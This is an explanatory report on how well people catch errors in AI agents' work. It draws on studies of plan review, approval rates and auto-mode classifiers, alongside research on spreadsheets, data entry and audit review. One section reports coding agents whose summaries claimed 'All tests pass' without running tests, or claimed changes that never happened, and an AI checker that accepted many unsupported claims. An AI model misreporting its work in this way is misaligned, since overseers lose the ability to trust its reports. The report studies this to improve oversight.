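A bad process is a good reason to reject an answer. One person caught an error by noticing that the agent had skipped a required check of whether a reviewer had a child. But taking every appropriate step doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because the agent can still get one of the steps wrong. In the Tarnbeck payment, the agent picked the wrong supplier, yet a flowchart would show much the same steps that an experienced clerk might take, and it would look identical if the agent had picked the right one.

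A sensible sequence of steps is strong evidence that an answer is right only if such sequences accompany right answers much more often than wrong ones. That may have been true of older software that failed in obvious ways. Agents built on language models usually produce sensible steps, so the steps are little help in judging whether a particular name or number is right.

Supporting evidence can mislead in a similar way. One person accepted a wrong result because the display seemed to give evidence for every criterion they could think of. The matching fields on the Tarnbeck approval screen could have the same effect.

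Removing the process from the display isn't a good solution either. People using the specification said they lost context, and they went back to the full record eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. In their final design, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the record.

### Faster and more confident, but no more accurate

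The third study compared that design with Magentic-UI's ordinary record. Twelve new participants judged four answers using each one. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes per answer.

Overall accuracy was 77% with the new design and 73% with the ordinary record, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The reported averages imply that the new design didn't help people catch more errors, since they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The difference arose because they rejected two right answers with the ordinary record and none with the new design.

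When participants caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new design and 271 with the ordinary record. With so few people, this difference could be due to chance. When they missed an error, their average confidence in their judgement was 4.8 out of 7 with the new design and 3.6 with the ordinary record. The evidence for that difference is slightly stronger, but it comes from just 11 missed errors with each interface.

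The check marks may have contributed to the extra confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's own record, so a requirement the agent had wrongly recorded as met also got a green mark. In the Tarnbeck case, "Supplier identified" would have had one. People also tended to check what was easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere, as a finance manager might by checking only the amount on an invoice.

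The comparison may understate how much the design helps. Participants could use the web, and many did the task themselves, which would have reduced the difference between the interfaces. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday use. If so, both detection rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary work.

In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, confidence was also a poor guide to whether people had fixed a hidden defect. They fixed 28 of 71, and in 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better guide, at 10.8 minutes for the defects that people fixed and 5.8 for the others, though some of the extra time must have gone into fixing them.

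That study also tested whether an obvious failure makes people more careful afterwards. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is very rough. If it holds up, one correct result may be enough to make people less careful again.

### When the agent writes the record

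The shopper with the missing item relied on the agent's account of its work. In many systems, a person who returns to a finished task sees only the agent's own summary. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such summaries with automatic logs from 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents.

The median session had 59 actions, and the median summary made four claims. On average, a summary referred to 9.4% of the actions. An AI model given only the summary scored 0.20, where 1 is perfect, at reconstructing how many actions of each type the agent had taken.

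Leaving out most actions is reasonable, because a summary that listed all 59 would repeat the log. It matters more whether evidence supports the summary's claims. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running any tests. Another said it had sent its changes to the shared code repository, but the log contained no command that did so. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich note that the agents may have believed their claims.

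A payments agent could similarly report "supplier verified" after comparing two names. The manager would need to know what the agent did to verify the supplier. The paper recommends that interfaces flag any claimed result that no action verified.

Having another AI model check the summary may not be enough. A human coder checked 99 claims against the logs and judged 63 unsupported, but the AI model that the researchers used for the same job accepted 37 of those 63. The researchers therefore drew no conclusion from the model's estimate of how often claims were unsupported. The human coder's results can't be used to estimate that rate either, because the researchers chose the sample to cover each of the model's verdicts.

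They also tested whether summaries drift towards the original plan. They reduced the plan, the log and the summary to sequences of six types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands, and calculated

```
drift = share of the summary that matches the plan, in order
        − share of the summary that matches the log, in order
```

A positive score means the summary is closer to what the agent planned than to what it did. The median score was zero, but scores rose the further an agent had departed from its plan (correlation 0.55).

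Part of that pattern follows from how the score is defined. If the log contains every planned step in order, anything in the summary that matches the plan must also match the log, so the score can't be positive. The sessions in which agents abandoned most of their plans are more informative, because a summary could have matched either the plan or the log. In those sessions, summaries tended to match the plan, even after the researchers adjusted for the lengths of the plan, log and summary.

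A summary that reads like the approved plan can mislead an approver into thinking the agent kept to that plan. But the measure is too coarse to be informative about Tarnbeck, because looking up the right supplier and looking up the wrong one both count as "reading".

These were all coding sessions, mostly with Claude Code. Departing from a plan didn't predict whether developers later changed or removed the agent's code, probably because a good agent changes its plan when it finds new information.

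### Approving the plan first

If people have trouble finding an error afterwards, they might do better to correct the plan before the agent acts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six everyday tasks in a simulation. One group could edit the plan, a second could correct each action as the agent carried out the plan, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither.

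The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which was already old when the study came out. Its error rates can't be applied to current agents, but people's reactions to its plans may still be informative, because the plans were clear and well organised even when they were wrong.

Experts scored each plan from 1 to 5, where 5 meant it covered every requirement with all the necessary details. The third column combines the two groups that couldn't edit the plan and shows the share who said they trusted it to produce a correct outcome.

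| Task | Plan score | Trusted the plan | Right result: no control | Plan only | Actions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency transactions | 2 | 84% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | 3 | 84% | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| TV repair booking | 3 | 94% | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarms | 5 | 95% | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Flights | 5 | 86% | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |

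On average, people trusted the three flawed plans as often as the three good ones, 87% of the time. He and colleagues suggest the flawed plans were convincing because they were logically organised and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant said, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement."

Trusting a flawed plan wasn't always a mistake. The agent got the card payment right in 78% of the runs that nobody controlled, even though its plan scored only 3. The currency task is a clearer example of misplaced trust, because the original plan never produced the right result. The user wanted to buy €10,000 and sell $5,000, and the plan put both transactions in one step. The software could carry out only one action per step, so it skipped one of them.

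The tutorial had explained this rule, and people who could edit the plan had a button for splitting a step. Even so, only 10% to 13% of them ended up with the right result. A single step with instructions to make two transactions looks complete to a reader. To spot the problem, people had to know how the software would carry out those instructions.

Editing also made good plans worse. The alarm plan started with a perfect score, but its average score fell to 4.3 in one of the two groups that could edit it and to 4.8 in the other, and fewer alarms were set correctly. Across all six tasks, 47% of results were correct when people could edit only the plan, 53% when they could correct only the actions, 56% when they could do both, and 54% when they could change neither. These differences could be due to chance.

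Control also didn't make people better at knowing when to trust the result. Their trust matched the actual outcome about 65% of the time in all four groups. Taking part increased their mental workload and lowered their confidence. Lower confidence is arguably better than the extra confidence that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' interface produced, but people's doubts weren't focused on the tasks that had gone wrong.

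The trip to Japan is the task most like the Tarnbeck payment. The plan was correct, but while carrying it out the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't meet the user's request, so editing the plan couldn't fix the error. People who could correct the agent's actions got the right result 22% or 23% of the time, compared with 3% to 6% for those who couldn't. But about three-quarters of the people who could have stopped the wrong choice still got a wrong result.

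Of 717 runs that started from a plan with a perfect score, 235 ended with the wrong result. In nearly half of those 235, the agent took the right kind of action but filled in a wrong detail. Choosing the wrong Tarnbeck is the same kind of error, though a current agent would make such errors far less often.

### Getting people to question a plan

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, found more benefit from plans. In their study, 48 people supervised agents on live websites under four arrangements. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based arrangements, but these arrangements did much less to help people stop a problematic action once it was visible. Whether people stepped in depended partly on whether they recognised that they needed to make a decision.

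This fits the other experiments. A plan can help the agent avoid some mistakes even if nobody stays alert afterwards, but it does little to help a person later recognise the mistakes it didn't prevent.

The benefit also depends on someone reading the plan carefully. In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners. Six skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or hurried through the review. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect the result. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. That approach is sensible for code but riskier for payments, where the result is hard to undo and the final screen may show very little.

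Even careful readers can miss a problem caused by a fact that the plan leaves out. One practitioner described a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction, which another team had documented deep in its own wiki. The restriction wasn't in the plan, so only a reader who already knew about it could notice that it was missing. Similarly, a plan for paying the manufacturer's invoices wouldn't show that the supplier list includes two firms called Tarnbeck.

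Felder and colleagues built Waypoint to direct attention to such weaknesses. It divides a coding agent's plan into parts and lists the agent's assumptions, its decisions and the criteria the finished work must meet. The developer can challenge an assumption, edit part of the plan or add a criterion. The agent then revises the plan, and the developer can inspect the changes before authorising the work.

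Sixteen developers used both Waypoint and the ordinary plan modes of Claude Code and Codex. With Waypoint, more of their changes concerned what the software should do and how to verify it, and fewer concerned how the plan was presented. They also felt more in control, but took longer. These results are encouraging, but the comparison measured what the developers changed, not how many flawed plans they caught. As in Yan's experiment, feeling in control is a poor guide to how many errors people catch.

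### Which errors a plan can reveal

*The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, divides an agent's work into turning a goal into a plan and carrying out that plan. Each stage can introduce errors. Reviewing the plan can prevent an upstream error if it is already in the plan and the reviewer knows enough to recognise it.

The plan for the Tarnbeck payment might have said:

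1. Search the supplier list for the VAT number on the invoice. If there is no match, use the closest name.
2. Take the bank account from the supplier record.
3. Look for a purchase order among that supplier's open orders.

An experienced accounts clerk could object that similar names are weak evidence of identity, and that a search limited to one supplier's orders can't reveal that the agent has the wrong supplier. The clerk could spot both weaknesses before the agent opens any invoices.

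A reviewer who sees only the plan can't see the wrong supplier, because the agent hasn't chosen one yet. The same plan would lead to the right firm for most invoices and the wrong one for Tarnbeck's. The reviewer can't tell those cases apart, just as an approver can't tell apart two identical payment lines.

The reviewer can still add a check that will catch the error later. For example, the plan could require the agent to compare the account number on the invoice with the one in the supplier record and stop if they differ. That rule would have stopped the Tarnbeck payment. It would also stop payments to suppliers that had changed banks, but a company should be checking those anyway. If a reviewer spent half an hour on the plan and then used it for 1,000 payments, the review would take much less time than having a person check each supplier match, which took nearly three hours per thousand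 in the earlier illustration.

The company would also have to make sure that the agent carried out the check. The coding agents in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study abandoned an average of 28% of the steps in their stated plans. Liu and colleagues (cited by Felder and colleagues) analysed 16,991 runs of programming agents and found that the agents often departed from the plans they had been given, and that bad plans led to worse results than no plan. It would be safer to build the comparison of account numbers into the payment software, so that a payment couldn't go ahead without it.

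People sometimes assume that an agent followed the plan they approved. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers and identified four kinds of oversight: planning with the agent, setting limits in advance, watching the work and reviewing it afterwards. According to Felder and colleagues' account of those interviews, some developers relied on the agent to have followed the plan so that they could review less of the code. In accounts payable, the same reliance would mean skipping the later check that could catch a wrong supplier, even though approving the plan could not have caught that error.

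Facts can also change after the plan is approved. In tests reported in *EnvOS* (2026), a record changed without notice while an agent based on Claude Opus 5 was working. The agent failed all ten runs in which the final review step didn't show the record again, and succeeded in all ten in which it showed the current version. The agent was reviewing its own work, but a human approver would need the current version just as much. A fresh copy of the supplier record would not have exposed the Tarnbeck error, though, because the record had not changed.

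## Studies of people checking spreadsheets, entered data and audit files

People also miss errors when no AI is involved. For decades, researchers have asked people to check spreadsheets, typed data and audit files that other people had prepared. Most of the spreadsheet inspectors knew they were looking for errors and had no other work to do, so neither trust in an AI agent nor divided attention can explain what they missed.

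### Inspecting a finished spreadsheet

Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, gave 60 students a spreadsheet with eight planted errors. Working alone, they caught 63% of the errors. They then inspected it again in groups of three, and the groups caught 83%. No group found an error that all its members had missed alone, and one group missed an error that a member had already found.

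The students had to keep working for 45 minutes. Panko (2006), in *Compliance-Appropriate Spreadsheet Testing*, adds that other students, who could stop when they felt finished, took 32 minutes on average and found 52% of the errors. People seem to stop checking well before they have found all the errors.

These rates are typical. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) gives an average detection rate of 60% across nine experiments with over 1,000 people. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' last study, the people who judged agents' answers did about as well, catching 13 of 24 wrong ones. The tasks are too different to show whether AI makes checking harder, but the spreadsheet experiments show that people miss a large share of errors even without AI.

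The evidence on whether experience helps people find errors is mixed. In a 1993 experiment that Panko cites, accountants found slightly more errors than other people, while experienced spreadsheet users worked faster but found no more than novices. Bishop and McDaid (2008) report a larger gap in *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, where 13 professionals corrected 72% of 42 planted errors and 34 accounting and finance students corrected 58%.

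Bishop and McDaid also calculated what groups of three students would have caught by pooling their results. The table compares their figure and Panko's with the rates expected if people missed errors independently. The last row shows an experiment by Johnson and Tjahjono on inspecting computer code, which Panko describes in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007).

| Experiment | One person | Three people | Three people, if misses were independent |
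|---|---|---|---|
| Panko, spreadsheet | 63% | 83% | 95% |
| Bishop and McDaid, spreadsheet (simulated groups) | 58% | 81% | 93% |
| Johnson and Tjahjono, computer code | 23% | 44% | 54% |

In both spreadsheet experiments, people inspected alone before anyone pooled the results, so the shortfall isn't explained by the tendency people can have to make less effort when they share a check. Some errors are hard for everybody to find, as in the earlier calculations about adding a second approver.

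### Errors that leave no trace

Some of the errors people miss are in places they never look. Bishop and McDaid recorded which cells each person selected, and the number of cells inspected accounted for 64% of the variation in how many errors people corrected.

But people also look straight at errors and miss them. One formula in the same experiment gave a warning when spending passed 7,000, although instructions on the spreadsheet put the limit at 70,000. Only 38% of the professionals corrected it, compared with 58% of the students. Nearly all the professionals checked the cell twice, and those who missed the error spent only slightly less time on the cell than those who fixed it. Bishop and McDaid suggest that the professionals understood the formula's logic so easily that they didn't examine it closely. The formula was well formed and, as with the Tarnbeck payment line, a person could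 tell that it was wrong only by comparing it with another source, in this case the instructions.

Planted errors may differ from the ones people make naturally. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) therefore used 44 spreadsheets that students had built from a written description of a company, containing 97 errors the students had made themselves. Other students inspected the spreadsheets and found 56% of the errors. They found 69% of execution errors, in which the builder typed something other than what they intended, but only 48% of planning errors, in which the builder typed what they intended but the plan was wrong. The 69% figure is based on just 16 errors, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

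Aurigemma and Panko explain that a planning error happens in the spreadsheet builder's head and may leave no trace in the spreadsheet. The agent's choice of the wrong Tarnbeck resembles this kind of error.

Software that scanned the finished spreadsheets did far worse than people. Five students ran two error-checking programs over them and judged that the programs had usefully flagged an error in 5 of 970 opportunities. In a study of 50 working business spreadsheets, software found most of the errors that were detected, but nobody knows how many were missed.

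Missing items may be the hardest errors to notice. Panko (2008), in *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors*, describes a 1984 study by Allwood in which students solving mathematical problems noticed 83% of their execution errors as they worked, but none of the steps they had skipped. Panko concludes that inspectors who examine only the spreadsheet are likely to miss many errors, and that they should also examine the requirements and the design.

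Many people do much less than that and only look over the results to see whether they seem reasonable. Panko (2000), in *Spreadsheet Errors*, calls this a "whiskey cure", after the most popular cold remedy that doesn't work. He thinks it is worth doing but is no reason to stop checking. Panko (2007) adds that there is no evidence that it catches even the most serious errors. A person needs to know the right total to recognise a wrong one, and often the only place to get it is the spreadsheet itself.

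### Entering the data twice

Typed data is easy to produce a second time for comparison. In double entry, someone types the form in again, and a computer lists every difference between the two versions. In visual checking, a person instead compares the entries on the screen with the original paper form.

Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 students to visual checking, double entry or typing the data once with no check. Each student entered 30 forms. Visual checking left about 31 times as many errors as double entry and was not significantly better than no check.

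Later studies found smaller differences. In *Double Entry*, Maxim, Curtis and colleagues (2015) had 101 students check 20 forms that someone had already typed in with deliberate errors. Visual checking left 2.4 times as many errors as double entry. Reading the form aloud while looking at the screen left twice as many, and listening to a partner read it left 4.7 times as many. The paper also cites a study in which the other methods left only 20% more errors than double entry. These ratios are unstable because double entry leaves so few errors that a handful more can change them greatly. But double entry left the fewest errors in each of these studies, including the largest, *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods* (Barchard, Freeman and colleagues, 2019), which had 412 students.

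Double entry took 45% longer than visual checking in Maxim and colleagues' study, but the extra time alone probably doesn't explain why it was more accurate. Angosta, Ebmeyer and colleagues (2016), in *Full speed ahead*, found only a weak correlation (0.14) between how long 154 students spent and how many entries were correct at the end, and it could have been due to chance. However, many students had perfect scores, which would hide some of the benefit of taking longer.

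A more likely explanation is that double entry doesn't rely on a person noticing errors. Suppose a typist gets one entry in 100 wrong, so 1,000 entries contain ten errors. A reader who catches 60% of them leaves four. With double entry, an error gets through only if a second typist makes the same mistake in the same entry. A second typist with the same error rate would mistype about 1% of the entries the first got wrong, and not always in the same way, so fewer than one error in 10,000 entries should get through.

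In practice, double entry falls short of this for two reasons. The typists' errors aren't fully independent, because a badly written 7 can look like a 1 to both of them. People also make mistakes when they resolve the differences. Barchard and colleagues found that whenever students using double entry left an error, they had made the two versions match, sometimes by introducing a new error. The researchers suggest having a new person correct mismatches by checking the original forms. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* describes a version of double entry in which two people type the data separately and a third settles the differences.

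According to *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry*, which draws on earlier research, double entry remains superior whether two people each enter the data once or one person enters it twice. Dual approval in a finance department, by contrast, often involves a second person who doesn't produce a second result to compare with the first.

A second entry can expose only errors made after the two versions separate. If the form is wrong, both typists will copy the mistake. Two clerks who each typed the bank account from the Tarnbeck Electrical Systems record would enter the same number, and the payment would still go to the wrong firm.

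### Reviewing a colleague's audit file

Auditors examine a company's accounts and give an opinion on them. Junior auditors carry out many of the tests and write them up in working papers, which more senior colleagues review. Reviewing these papers is similar to approving a payment prepared by an AI agent, because the reviewer sees both the work and someone else's conclusion from it.

In *The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator*, Gold, Gronewold and Salterio (2010) summarise earlier experiments in which reviewers rarely found more than half of the planted errors. Researchers divide these errors into mechanical ones, such as a wrong calculation or a miscopied number, and conceptual ones, such as using the wrong test or misinterpreting its result.

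Reviewers at different ranks tend to catch different kinds of error. Harding and Trotman (1999), in *Hierarchical Differences in Audit Workpaper Review Performance*, found that junior staff identified mechanical errors more accurately than seniors, who did better on conceptual errors. Owhoso, Messier and Lynch (2002), in *Error detection by industry-specialized teams during sequential audit review*, found that seniors caught more mechanical errors than managers, who caught more conceptual ones. When both worked in the industry they specialised in, each caught errors the other had missed.

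A second approver may add more if they do a different job from the first. A finance manager might be good at judging whether the company should be paying for a wiring inspection, but worse than an accounts clerk at spotting that two account numbers differ. But limiting each approver to one kind of error may not help. Bamber and Ramsay report in *Workpaper Reviews* that dividing the work this way didn't make reviews more efficient, and that earlier research had found it made them less effective.

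Practice at the underlying work also seems to help. In an experiment by Carrasco (2016), junior auditors who had prepared basic audit tasks before reviewing files found more planted mechanical errors than those who had only reviewed. This gives some support to Mitchell and colleagues' advice that people who oversee agents should regularly do the work themselves, although the experiment did not measure how quickly the benefit fades when people stop practising.

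How preparers present their work can affect what reviewers find. Auditors often know who will review a file and may emphasise what that person cares about, which researchers call stylization. In a 2003 experiment by Tan and Trotman, which Gold and colleagues cite, detection depended partly on which kinds of error the preparer had emphasised and partly on how alert the reviewer was to such tailoring. *A field-based analysis of audit workpaper review*, by Fargher, Mayorga and Trotman, also documented stylization among public-sector auditors. An agent's approval screen could unintentionally have a similar effect. If it prominently displays "purchase order matched", the manager may focus on the order and spend little time on the payee.

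Reviewers may also lean towards the preparer's conclusion. Vicky Hoffman and Michele Frank asked nearly 120 managers and senior managers at the four largest accounting firms whether they agreed with an audit team's decision about a $1.2 million inventory write-down. According to Compliance Week, some reviewers may give the team the benefit of the doubt even when they try not to. If approvers do the same with an agent, they have another reason to commit to an answer before seeing the agent's.

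Reviewers are also too sure of their judgements. *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* (Harding, Hughes and Trotman, 2005) found that reviewers were overconfident about both kinds of error, with no difference between junior staff and seniors. Panko's students were also overconfident when they inspected alone.

Auditors can miss an earlier error when a company's method for estimating a figure leaves something out. Reviewing the calculation more carefully may not reveal the omission, because every later step can be correct. According to *How Do Auditors Address Control Deficiencies that Bias Accounting Estimates?*, audit inspectors often attribute errors in this area to too much reliance on management's own process. The study examined whether auditors recognise that reviewing such a process isn't enough, and which other tests they choose.

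A reviewer who finds an error may not report it. Gold and colleagues asked more than 190 auditors how they would respond to finding an error after the formal review had ended. They were more willing to report their own errors than a colleague's, and more willing in an office that accepted mistakes as part of work than in one that assigned blame. Both effects appeared for mechanical errors but not for conceptual ones. A finance manager who realises on Monday that Friday's payment went to the wrong firm faces a similar choice, and reporting the error sooner improves the chance of recovering the money.

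All these reviewers were checking work done by people. An AI agent may make different mistakes and present them more neatly, so the detection rates may not hold for AI-prepared files.

### Looking up the supplier again

Independent re-performance means repeating a step from the original documents, without seeing the first result, and then comparing the two. Double entry applies it to typing. For the Tarnbeck payment, the step to repeat is the supplier search, and the manager could use the contract for the wiring inspection:

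1. The approval screen shows the invoice but hides the supplier record, bank account and purchase order that the agent chose.
2. The manager finds the contract by looking up the job and the plant. It names Tarnbeck Electrical Services Ltd and gives the firm's address.
3. The manager searches the supplier list for that address, finds "Tarnbeck Elec Svcs", and enters that record's number.
4. The software compares this number with the agent's choice and holds the payment because they differ.

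Where the manager starts the check matters a great deal. If they looked for a contract under the payee on the approval screen, they would find a genuine agreement with Tarnbeck Electrical Systems for the refrigeration controls and feel reassured. The agent made the same mistake when it searched for a purchase order. Searching the supplier list by name would also be risky, because the abbreviated record that misled the agent could mislead the manager too.

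Repeating the search takes much longer than rereading the screen. In the thousand-payment illustration, the agent picks the wrong supplier about ten times. Suppose rereading takes 16 seconds per payment and catches two of those ten errors, while a fresh lookup takes two minutes and catches nine. Two may be a generous estimate for rereading when everything on the screen is consistent.

| Check | Hours per 1,000 payments | Wrong suppliers caught, of 10 |
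|---|---|---|
| Reread every screen | 4.4 | 2 |
| Reread every screen and look up every supplier again | 37.8 | 9 |
| Reread every screen and look up only the 100 suppliers that the agent matched without a VAT number | 7.8 | 9 |

Looking up every supplier takes almost five extra hours for each additional error caught. Limiting the lookups to suppliers that the agent matched by name or address cuts this to about half an hour, if all ten wrong matches are in that group. A company that often pays invoices as large as Tarnbeck's would probably find that worthwhile.

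Automatically comparing account numbers, as suggested earlier, takes much less work than checking the contract. But the contract is more useful when the invoice has no account number or is forged, because a fraudster will put their own account number on a forged invoice.

A fresh lookup checks only the supplier match. The other 49 or so flawed payments in the illustration contain errors from different steps, and the manager would have to catch those another way. Repeating all six steps would catch more of them, but the company would be doing most of the agent's work by hand.

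The company also needs a rule for when the two answers differ. A manager who knows the agent is usually right may assume the mistake was their own and change their answer to match, as the students in Barchard and colleagues' study did with their entries. A third person could settle the difference by checking the invoice and the contract. If managers made two mistakes in the 100 lookups, that person would have about 11 cases to settle per thousand payments, which would take about 55 minutes at five minutes each.

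## What records, interviews and surveys show about approval in use

Companies record what approvers click in ordinary work, and approvers can describe what they do, but outside experiments nobody knows which items are wrong. Most of this evidence comes from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that software engineering made up nearly half of the agent actions sampled from business customers, and finance no more than a few percent.

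### Prompts, plans and standing permissions

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, according to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement. A plan comes once, before the work starts, and a user may reject it just to ask for a change. Prompts come dozens or hundreds of times a day, often in the middle of a project, and most are for routine commands. Felder and colleagues cite a higher approval rate for plans, 82%, in another coding system.

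Many users have arranged to see fewer prompts:

| What users did | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrote a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt | 49.5% of active command-line users |
| Turned prompts off at some point, or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% of users |
| Began work with prompts already off | 25% of interactive sessions |

The first figure is from June 2026, when it was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether those are shares of all active users or only of users with rules.

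A standing permission approves requests that nobody has seen yet. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives an example from OpenAI's Codex, in which a user wanted to replace one word in one file. The prompt showed a script for the edit and included an option to stop asking about the command that edits files in place. A user who accepts that option approves one harmless edit and every later edit made with the same command. If the food manufacturer had had a rule to pay Tarnbeck Electrical Systems without asking, the wrong payment would never have reached the finance manager for approval.

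The 97% approval rate covers only the prompts that people saw, so the share of agent actions that go ahead unchallenged must be higher. Anthropic's earlier account of auto mode gave a rate of 93%, so refusals fell from 7% of prompts to 3%. Agents may have made fewer bad requests, users may have paid less attention, or the newer users may have differed from the earlier ones.

### What an approval rate can and can't show

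Three numbers determine an approval rate: the share of requests that are bad (p), the share of bad requests that the approver refuses (d), and the share of good requests that the approver refuses by mistake (f).

```
approval rate = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)
```

Very different approvers can have the same rate. Each of these three invented approvers refuses 30 requests in every 1,000:

| Approver | Bad requests | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused | Bad requests approved |
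|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Catches a third of bad requests | 60 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Refuses at random | 100 | 3 | 27 | 97 |

The approval rate limits how many errors an approver can have caught. In the earlier illustration, 59 of 1,000 payments were flawed. A finance manager who approved 97% of the 1,000 would have refused only 30, so at least 29 flawed payments would have gone through even if every refusal was correct.

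To estimate how many bad requests get through, a company could take random samples of approved and refused requests and have a second reviewer judge them without knowing the original decisions. The approved sample would have to be large. If 2 in every 1,000 approved requests were bad, a sample of 1,000 might contain from none to five, while a sample of 10,000 would usually contain between 12 and 29. The reviewer would also need the documents behind each request. Someone who saw only the Tarnbeck payment line would approve it again, and the company would count the original approval as correct.

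### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has also compared outcomes in Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for the severity of any harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Deleting rows from a live database would score 7 for severity.

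At that level or above, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode, where a classifier checks the agent's actions. Auto mode also had a lower rate of such harm at every other severity level that Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 12 of which caused serious harm. If the systems flagged those 12 along with 178 harmless manual sessions and 488 harmless auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two modes were equally safe. Auto mode lets the agent work for longer without stopping, which could produce more false alarms per session. The longer work could also produce more harm per session, which would make auto mode look worse than it is.

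Users also chose which mode to work in. Anthropic advises them to review high-stakes changes themselves, and those who do so use manual approval for some of the most dangerous work. This might explain a gap in the most severe harm, but it less obviously explains the gap in minor harm.

A person may not have seen every action in a "manually approved" session. Someone with a broad standing rule may never have been asked about the command that did the damage, whereas auto mode ignores the broadest rules and checks those commands. Part of the gap could therefore come from comparing an automatic check with no check. Anthropic could settle this by reporting how many of the harmful actions had appeared in a prompt.

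A model graded the sessions, and it may overlook the same kinds of harm as auto mode's classifier. The classifier would let those harmful actions through, the grader would fail to count them, and auto mode would look safer than it was. Grading mistakes that were equally common in both groups would be unlikely to create a gap. People could test for this bias by grading a sample from each group without knowing which mode the user had chosen.

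Despite these problems, the result points in the same direction as the experiment with 1,053 testers, in which the classifier and the testers judged the same commands. Together, the two results make it likely that auto mode stops more dangerous coding commands than typical users do, but they don't show how auto mode compares with a careful reviewer.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other apps on those plans. When auto mode's classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. In an August blog post, the software developer Simon Willison agreed that constant requests to click "OK" won't make people behave safely, but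 he wanted more independent evidence and said he would prefer to run agents where they can't reach anything that could cause harm.

### Approving less and interrupting more

People who turn off approval requests may still oversee the work. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who had used it for around 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (continuous stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

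The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a more sceptical interpretation of the same figures: experienced users don't intervene much more often. The interruption rate nearly doubled, but experienced users still let more than nine in ten turns finish without interruption.

The experienced users may also have been different from the start. The study covered people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out had averaged about five a day. Heavy users may set harder tasks, which need more correction. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility. It also acknowledges that everyone starts on manual approval in Claude Code, so some of the change may just be people adjusting the settings.

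Users interrupt agents for many reasons other than catching errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, the user already had enough help or wanted to take over the next step. If the 32% figure holds for experienced users, they interrupt to correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns.

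Other evidence makes it doubtful that most people watch closely. Dhanorkar and Passi's interviews, as Felder and colleagues summarise them, found that developers rarely monitored agents in real time. Among Anthropic's business customers, a model that classified agent actions detected some form of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Long tasks have more steps where an error can enter, and people also seem to supervise them least.

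This style of oversight suits software better than payments. Programmers can test and review code before release, and Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work may take much more effort in finance. Watching an agent also helps only if something looks wrong. In the Tarnbeck case, someone following the agent live would have seen it search for a supplier and find one, which would have looked normal.

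### What reports of damaged files show

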